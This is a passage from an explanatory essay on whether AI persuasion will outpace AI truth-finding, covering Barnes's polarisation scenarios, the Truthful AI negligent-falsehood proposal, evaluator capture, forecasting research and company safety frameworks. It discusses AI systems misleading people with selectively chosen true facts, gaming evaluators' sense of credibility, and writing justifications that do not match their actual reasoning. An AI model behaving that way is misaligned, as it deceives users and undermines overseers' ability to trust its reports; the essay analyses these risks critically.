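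McKenna's claim that few companies can enter this market is less convincing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a laptop, which suggests that even a small campaign can now produce persuasive arguments in bulk, though getting people to read them is much harder. If people increasingly learn about public issues by asking an assistant, its developer will have a good deal of the power McKenna fears, whoever wrote the arguments.

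Rules about acceptable persuasion may not settle the matter either. If everyone agreed that AI should argue only for true conclusions, health officials might use it to promote a new vaccine. Supporters would consider this responsible, but sceptics would consider it manipulation. McKenna expects disputes like this to make people suspicious of the technology itself.

### Groups that shut out rival persuaders

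In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes bases her scenarios on how people would react to a rival group's AI if they thought it could convince them of anything. They would have good reason not to talk to it, and even more reason to keep their children away from it. She sees ideologies as competing for followers, and those that spread aggressively and keep their members have an advantage. At present, children and converts absorb a group's ideas imperfectly, and true ideas have some advantage over false ones, but persuasive AI could weaken both of these limits on how ideologies spread.

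In her pessimistic scenario, written in 2021 and set ten years later, people use AI preachers and political coaches that make their existing views more extreme. Some need protective filters, and ideological groups become almost completely isolated from each other. People's beliefs depend more on who has the power to promote them than on the quality of the arguments, and society makes mistakes like Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists. In her milder central scenario, people are more polarised, and about 1% have given money to a cult that uses AI or regularly talk with its chatbot.

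Barnes suspects there is a point of no return. Once very persuasive systems are widespread, the people who control them could take over any effort to make AI truthful. But if most people adopt reliable AI filters first, the filters could protect them. On this view, it matters a great deal whether AI first becomes good at persuading people or at helping them find the truth, even if it eventually becomes excellent at both.

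Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, made a similar prediction, with dates, in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to surge from 2024, and Western liberals and conservatives to be using separate technology by 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this". Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many people on the left stayed. Kokotajlo suggests that technology companies also became less openly partisan, which gave conservatives less reason to build their own platforms.

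He remains very uncertain about how much AI propaganda there is, because the people running bots don't publish their results. He admits he still reads Reddit comments to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows bots could easily distort those comments.

His mistake is informative because he got much else right and didn't simply overestimate AI. He correctly predicted the rise of AI assistants, and his forecast that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026 was too low. But his failed prediction is only a weak test of whether people would separate to escape powerful persuaders, since large effects of AI persuasion have been hard to find outside experiments.

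Collier also observed that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers to many controversial political questions, probably because they learn from similar texts. If so, the more immediate risk may be that people's views become too alike.

### What researchers have observed so far

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on how AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. Its 30 authors include several of the researchers behind the persuasion experiments. Besides persuasion and manipulation, it describes *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand their thinking over to AI, and feedback loops between people and AI systems. It concludes that these loops are already making ideas more uniform and may later divide people into separate groups.

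*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a kind of offloading in which people let an AI form and maintain their beliefs. Nobody has to persuade a person who does this, because she adopts the AI's answer without weighing an argument. McKenna considers an extreme version in which everyone reads AI summaries without understanding the evidence behind them. He finds this easy to imagine, but he finds it hard to explain why people would stop examining evidence altogether.

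The data on offloading are weaker than the data on persuasion. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* cites a 2025 study in which frequent users of AI did worse on a critical thinking test, particularly those aged 17 to 25. That is a correlation, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Shaw and Nave's experiments are better evidence that people adopt a chatbot's mistakes, but they don't show a lasting loss of skill.

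The clearest example of a feedback loop is Bixonimania, a disease that apparently doesn't exist. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that it first appeared in preprints under the name of a fictitious researcher. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity then repeated it, as did human researchers who relied on AI. Someone who looked it up might have found four chatbots and several researchers in agreement, without knowing that they all depended on the same invention. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how the same thing could happen with news if AI systems write reports that other AI systems absorb and spread.

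Yang and colleagues argue that these mechanisms probably strengthen one another. For example, a persuasive AI might convince a journalist of a false claim, and readers who had stopped checking such claims would repeat it until it entered the next model's training data. Each step is plausible, but studies of individual conversations can't show how often the whole sequence happens. Yang and colleagues also say that AI could do more than any earlier technology to improve how people reason, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

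### Would people adapt?

Like Barnes, McKenna thinks evolution made people wary and hard to fool. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) offers some support, since people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. But in the debunking experiment by Boissin and colleagues, calling the AI a human expert made no significant difference. People suspicious enough to discount every outside argument will avoid some manipulation, but they will also miss corrections and behave much like the isolated groups in Barnes's scenarios.

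Rival AI advisers might expose each other's mistakes. Opposing AIs helped human judges in the debate experiments, but those judges had agreed to listen to both sides, and people who distrust the other side's AI won't listen to it. Rivals are also less useful when they have learned the same mistake, as with Bixonimania. *AI for epistemics* argues that feedback could make public reasoning much better or much worse. For instance, someone with a reliable adviser is well placed to choose the next one, while someone with a misleading adviser may choose another misleading one.

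Barnes believes that people who worried about declining public knowledge have usually been wrong, and that social media probably didn't increase polarisation. She therefore wants stronger evidence than usual before accepting that persuasive AI is a serious problem. This history makes it less likely that persuasion will run far ahead of truth-finding. It is less reassuring about what would happen if it did, since earlier technologies may have done little harm mainly because they weren't very persuasive.

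## What could make truth-finding keep pace?

Campaigns, charities and advertisers already pay for persuasion. Fewer people pay to hear unwelcome truths, so it may take outside pressure to make AI better at telling them. Some proposals would restrict what an AI may say, and others would fund research and tools that companies have little reason to build.

### A rule against negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed holding AI to a stricter standard than people. A human lie usually involves an intention to deceive, but nobody can say with confidence whether a language model intends or believes anything. The proposed standard therefore ignores intentions and forbids *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system should have been able to recognise as such. Whether a statement is negligent depends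 on the information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and the standard of evidence the field expects.

A chatbot states a negligent falsehood if it gives voters last year's registration deadline when this year's is on the official website, but not if it repeats an error on the website itself. As models improve, they should recognise more of their mistakes, so the standard for negligence can become stricter.

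Evans and colleagues considered requiring AI to say only what it believes, but saw that a company could get around this rule by training a sales assistant on material that exaggerates its product's benefits. The assistant would then repeat the exaggerations sincerely. The researchers would rather have certifiers test systems before release and adjudicators hear complaints afterwards, with penalties that rise steeply for the worst falsehoods.

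They doubt that competition alone would achieve this. Customers can't detect every falsehood, and some of the benefit of a truthful AI goes to people who never pay for it, because it makes AI statements in general more believable. They compare the problem to corruption, which persists in many countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms.

The evaluators wouldn't have to pick a side on contested questions. They could penalise an AI for stating without qualification that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but allow it to say that a high minimum wage doesn't seem to reduce employment in most places and that many people read the evidence differently. An AI could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

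In the closest thing to a test, researchers told GPT-4o to argue accurately. This more than halved its ability to promote conspiracy theories and barely affected its ability to debunk them. But the model was already finished when it got this instruction, and nobody had trained it to persuade people while penalizing it for falsehoods.

### Misleading someone with true statements

Suppose Bob wants to know whether Alice, a councillor, supports building more homes. She has voted on 40 housing projects and approved 12. An AI trained to win votes for her truthfully tells Bob about six projects she approved and one she rejected, which was on a flood plain.

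Bob thinks it equally likely that Alice approves about 70% of projects or about 30%. If he treats the seven votes as a fair sample, each approval multiplies the odds of the higher figure by 7/3, and the rejection divides them by the same amount. The odds become

(7/3)⁶ ÷ (7/3) = (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

He is now about 99% sure that Alice usually approves new homes, but she has approved only 30% of them. If he knew that the AI would have picked six approvals and one rejection from either record, he would learn nothing from the seven votes and would stay at 50%.

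Evans and colleagues want AI to avoid misleading people in this way too, but think the requirement is too vague to enforce directly. They hope that asking follow-up questions, a method they call *truthfulness amplification*, will help. Bob could ask, "Would I change my mind if I read her whole voting record?" If the AI answered no, that would be a negligent falsehood, which an adjudicator could check.

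Penalties could deter companies from misleading users even if only a few users ask the question that exposes it. If a misleading conversation earns a company $10 and 2% of users ask that question, a penalty of more than $500 per exposed case makes misleading people unprofitable. But an assistant that has talked with Bob for months may be able to predict whether he will ask. If it misleads only people who are very unlikely to ask, and one in 1,000 of them asks anyway, the penalty has to exceed $10,000. Giving the AI less information about Bob wouldn't solve the problem, because it needs to know him fairly well to avoid misleading him by accident.

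### Evaluators can measure only credibility

Evaluators can judge only whether a statement is credible given the evidence they have and accept, because they can't compare it directly with the truth. A company that trains its AI to pass their evaluations will therefore get one that says what they find credible, which is another case of Goodhart's law. The difference hardly matters for facts like registration deadlines, but it matters a great deal when most people, including the evaluators, share a comforting false belief. A company whose AI contradicted that belief would face public anger, and so would any certifier that defended it. An AI that repeated the belief might also have to misstate related facts to stay consistent.

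A rule against falsehoods could also push AIs towards misleading people in other ways. If a developer still rewards an AI for persuading people, the AI will tend to learn whatever methods the rule allows, such as selecting facts, telling stories or staying silent at the right moment. Even "I have no idea" can mislead when it comes from a system known to be expert, because listeners will conclude that the question is more uncertain than it is. Several AIs could each supply one part of a false conclusion, leaving no single statement to penalise. Certification might make these methods more effective by making people trust the systems that use them.

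Penalizing a company for how false its AI's statements are, rather than how much harm they do, creates a similar problem. Suppose an AI makes one glaring error and one subtle error in every 1,000 answers. The two do equal harm because people notice many of the glaring errors, but the penalty for a glaring error is four times as large. If the company can halve the rate of one kind of error only by doubling the rate of the other, it will choose an average of 0.5 glaring errors and two subtle ones per 1,000 answers. Its penalties then fall from five units to four, while the harm rises by 25%.

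These arguments are about what could happen, and nobody has measured how much harm would move. The rule would probably help most if developers also stopped rewarding persuasion and showed users examples of misleading but true statements, since warnings have reduced persuasion in experiments.

Evaluators could also test people instead of statements, by checking whether they answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related matters. Lukas Finnveden, who worked on *Truthful AI*, suggests this in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). People who had talked to the AI that favours Alice would probably overestimate how many projects she had approved, even though a fact-checker would have passed everything the AI said. Whoever chose the questions would have some influence over the result.

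### Research that companies may not pay for

A rule can prevent some bad answers, but that doesn't mean it will produce good ones. Finnveden wants AI's ability to persuade people of true things to improve faster than its ability to persuade them of anything at all. He also wants its ability to understand and predict the world to improve faster than its ability to build new technology, where feedback is usually quicker.

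Much of the work toward these goals could soon be obsolete. A team might spend a year writing detailed instructions for weighing evidence, only for the next model to do better without them. Methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise, a pattern AI researchers call the *bitter lesson*. Finnveden therefore favours projects that benefit from more computing power. He also avoids work that large companies already have strong reasons to do, such as making agents that can carry out longer tasks.

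One project that meets both conditions is to automate forecasting questions. Some AIs would write questions about tomorrow's news, others would answer them, and a third group would grade the answers against the next day's newspaper. This could produce a huge amount of training data without human raters.

The marking can also discourage overconfidence. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, an AI that says 70% has an average penalty of

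0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A forecaster that gives a probability of 95% has an average penalty of 0.27. Overstating confidence raises the forecaster's penalty, whereas it may help a persuader.

Daily news is little help with decisions whose results take years to appear. Finnveden suggests using forecasts one to 12 months ahead to learn which kinds of reasoning work, then having people apply those lessons to more distant questions. The lessons need to be simple enough for people to understand, for example, that arguments from analogy do badly. He would also have a separate team make AI advisers subtly misleading, to see whether people notice. If people miss the misleading advice on questions settled within a year, they shouldn't assume they would catch it on longer-term questions.

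By 2026, researchers had built some of the tools that could help truth-finding keep pace, such as Jaffe and Sherburn's automatic scoring of models' predictions about experiments. Forecasting AIs may still get the same questions wrong, since different models tend to make the same errors.

Another of Finnveden's projects would study which arguments and ways of talking with an AI lead people toward the truth on questions that are hard to verify. He thinks this is more urgent, because a model can be trained on only old text and then asked about later events, but people can't forget what they already know. The experiments with debates and quizzes are a start, though most used questions whose answers the researchers knew. Finnveden warns that methods that work on technical questions may not work on political ones.

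This kind of research suggests a way around Barnes's argument that persuasion is cheaper to train. When a question has a known answer, the developer can reward the AI when the person ends up with the right answer, rather than when they change their mind. Training an AI to inform people about such questions therefore needn't cost more than training it to persuade them.

However, the AI would still be learning to convince people, and someone could later instruct it to argue for falsehoods. It might also learn to use bad arguments for right answers. And any good habits it learned might not carry over to contested questions, as with penalties for provably wrong answers.

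### Answers that others can refute

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, published by Google researchers in March 2026, sets out what would justify trusting an AI as a source of knowledge. The AI should have shown that it is competent in the subject. It should be truthful, admit the limits of what it knows and revise its beliefs when the evidence changes. It should also present its claims so that others can prove them wrong if they are false (*falsifiability*).

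In practice, an AI advising on a flood wall would report which rainfall records it used, how it chose them and how much weight it gave to records that disagreed. It would also state what would change its conclusion, such as heavier storms than it assumed. An official with one afternoon to review the advice could then check the most important assumption instead of judging the explanation by how convincing it sounds.

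The proposal could also help with contested questions. The AI could separate Alice's voting record from inferences about what she will do and from opinions about whether that would be good, though it couldn't prove that she deserves Bob's vote. It could also explain whether people disagree because data are missing or because they interpret the same data differently. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, current models often confuse fact, inference, opinion and speculation.

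An AI might also write a convincing account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer. The paper acknowledges that current models can settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. An official can still use such an account to find mistakes in the evidence, but not to tell whether the AI deliberately left something out. The paper describes a framework and doesn't test whether such accounts help people make better decisions.

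### What companies and governments have committed to

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take if a model develops them. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

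OpenAI's revised framework was meant for severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion fits that description poorly. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, but the damage to public knowledge would probably build up slowly and be hard to trace to one model. Still, a drawback of removing persuasion was that the framework no longer set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to add safeguards before releasing a model.

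By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The definition includes no measure of how large a change in belief must be to count.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories agree to assess in their most advanced models. OpenAI and Google both signed, though OpenAI's own framework had stopped tracking that risk three months earlier. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Like Google DeepMind's threshold, it targets serious harm, so a model could pass both and still be much better at persuading people than at informing them.

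OpenAI's rules for everyday behaviour come closer to addressing that problem. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer asks for a particular perspective, and they shouldn't assume that someone wants one based on what they think that person would like to hear.

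Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports two of the Spec's examples. If a user has said they are a committed Democrat, the model should still give both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless the user asks for a partisan view. A model told to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means may not invent a death in the family to qualify for an exception.

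These cases are easy, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do when values conflict. Choosing which of Alice's 40 votes to mention is harder, since any short answer leaves most of them out. An earlier version of the Spec addressed this problem in principle. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, it barred models from steering users by emphasising some important perspectives and omitting others. That rule goes further than a ban on negligent falsehoods.

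Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help them learn it. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behaviour, and gives the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. Outsiders can still use the Spec to test whether a model behaves as its developer promised.

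### Who decides what is true?

Any enforced standard of truth gives power to whoever applies it. Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome of such a standard to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint evaluators who share its politics, and later evaluators might treat their rulings as precedents. If the later evaluators use AI systems that earlier ones certified as truthful, the original bias could last long after that government loses office.

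The danger extends to questions on which the evidence is clear. Biologists agree about evolution, but powerful groups would still like an official evaluator to deny it. Evans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to rely on evidence instead of precedent, publish their reasoning and reconsider old rulings. They would let an AI state almost any view as long as it made clear when evaluators would probably consider the view false. A ban on expressing some opinions even with that warning would be a sign that the system was going wrong.

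They also suggest having several evaluators, though they recognise that this gives political groups more targets. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 41%, but the chance that at least three are is under 1%. Five evaluators are therefore much safer than one if an AI company must satisfy a majority, but much more dangerous if the company can choose which one certifies it. A government that can pressure all five at once removes most of the benefit.

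Governments can also change an AI's answers without controlling any evaluator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) didn't let adaptations for particular users or places override its stronger principles, except to comply with the law. OpenAI promised to disclose significant changes due to local laws, especially those that could affect fundamental human rights. Disclosure would help people discount the model's answers, but wouldn't give them the information left out.

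Some rules don't require anyone to decide what is true. Finnveden suggests a law against paying companies to make their AI more favourable to the payer, and another against an AI systematically telling different audiences directly contradictory things. An investigator could enforce the first by tracing payments and the second by comparing transcripts. Neither would stop an AI from telling tenants about the homes Alice approved and homeowners about the ones she rejected. Finnveden is more cautious about laws against blatant falsehoods. He thinks such laws could be good with reasonable judges and a high threshold, but very bad if politicians used them to push an agenda.

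He also gives a reason to set up evaluators early. People who believe they are right expect a better method of finding the truth to support them, so rival groups may agree on a method before they know what results it will give. Once the results contradict one group's beliefs, that group has a reason to oppose the method.
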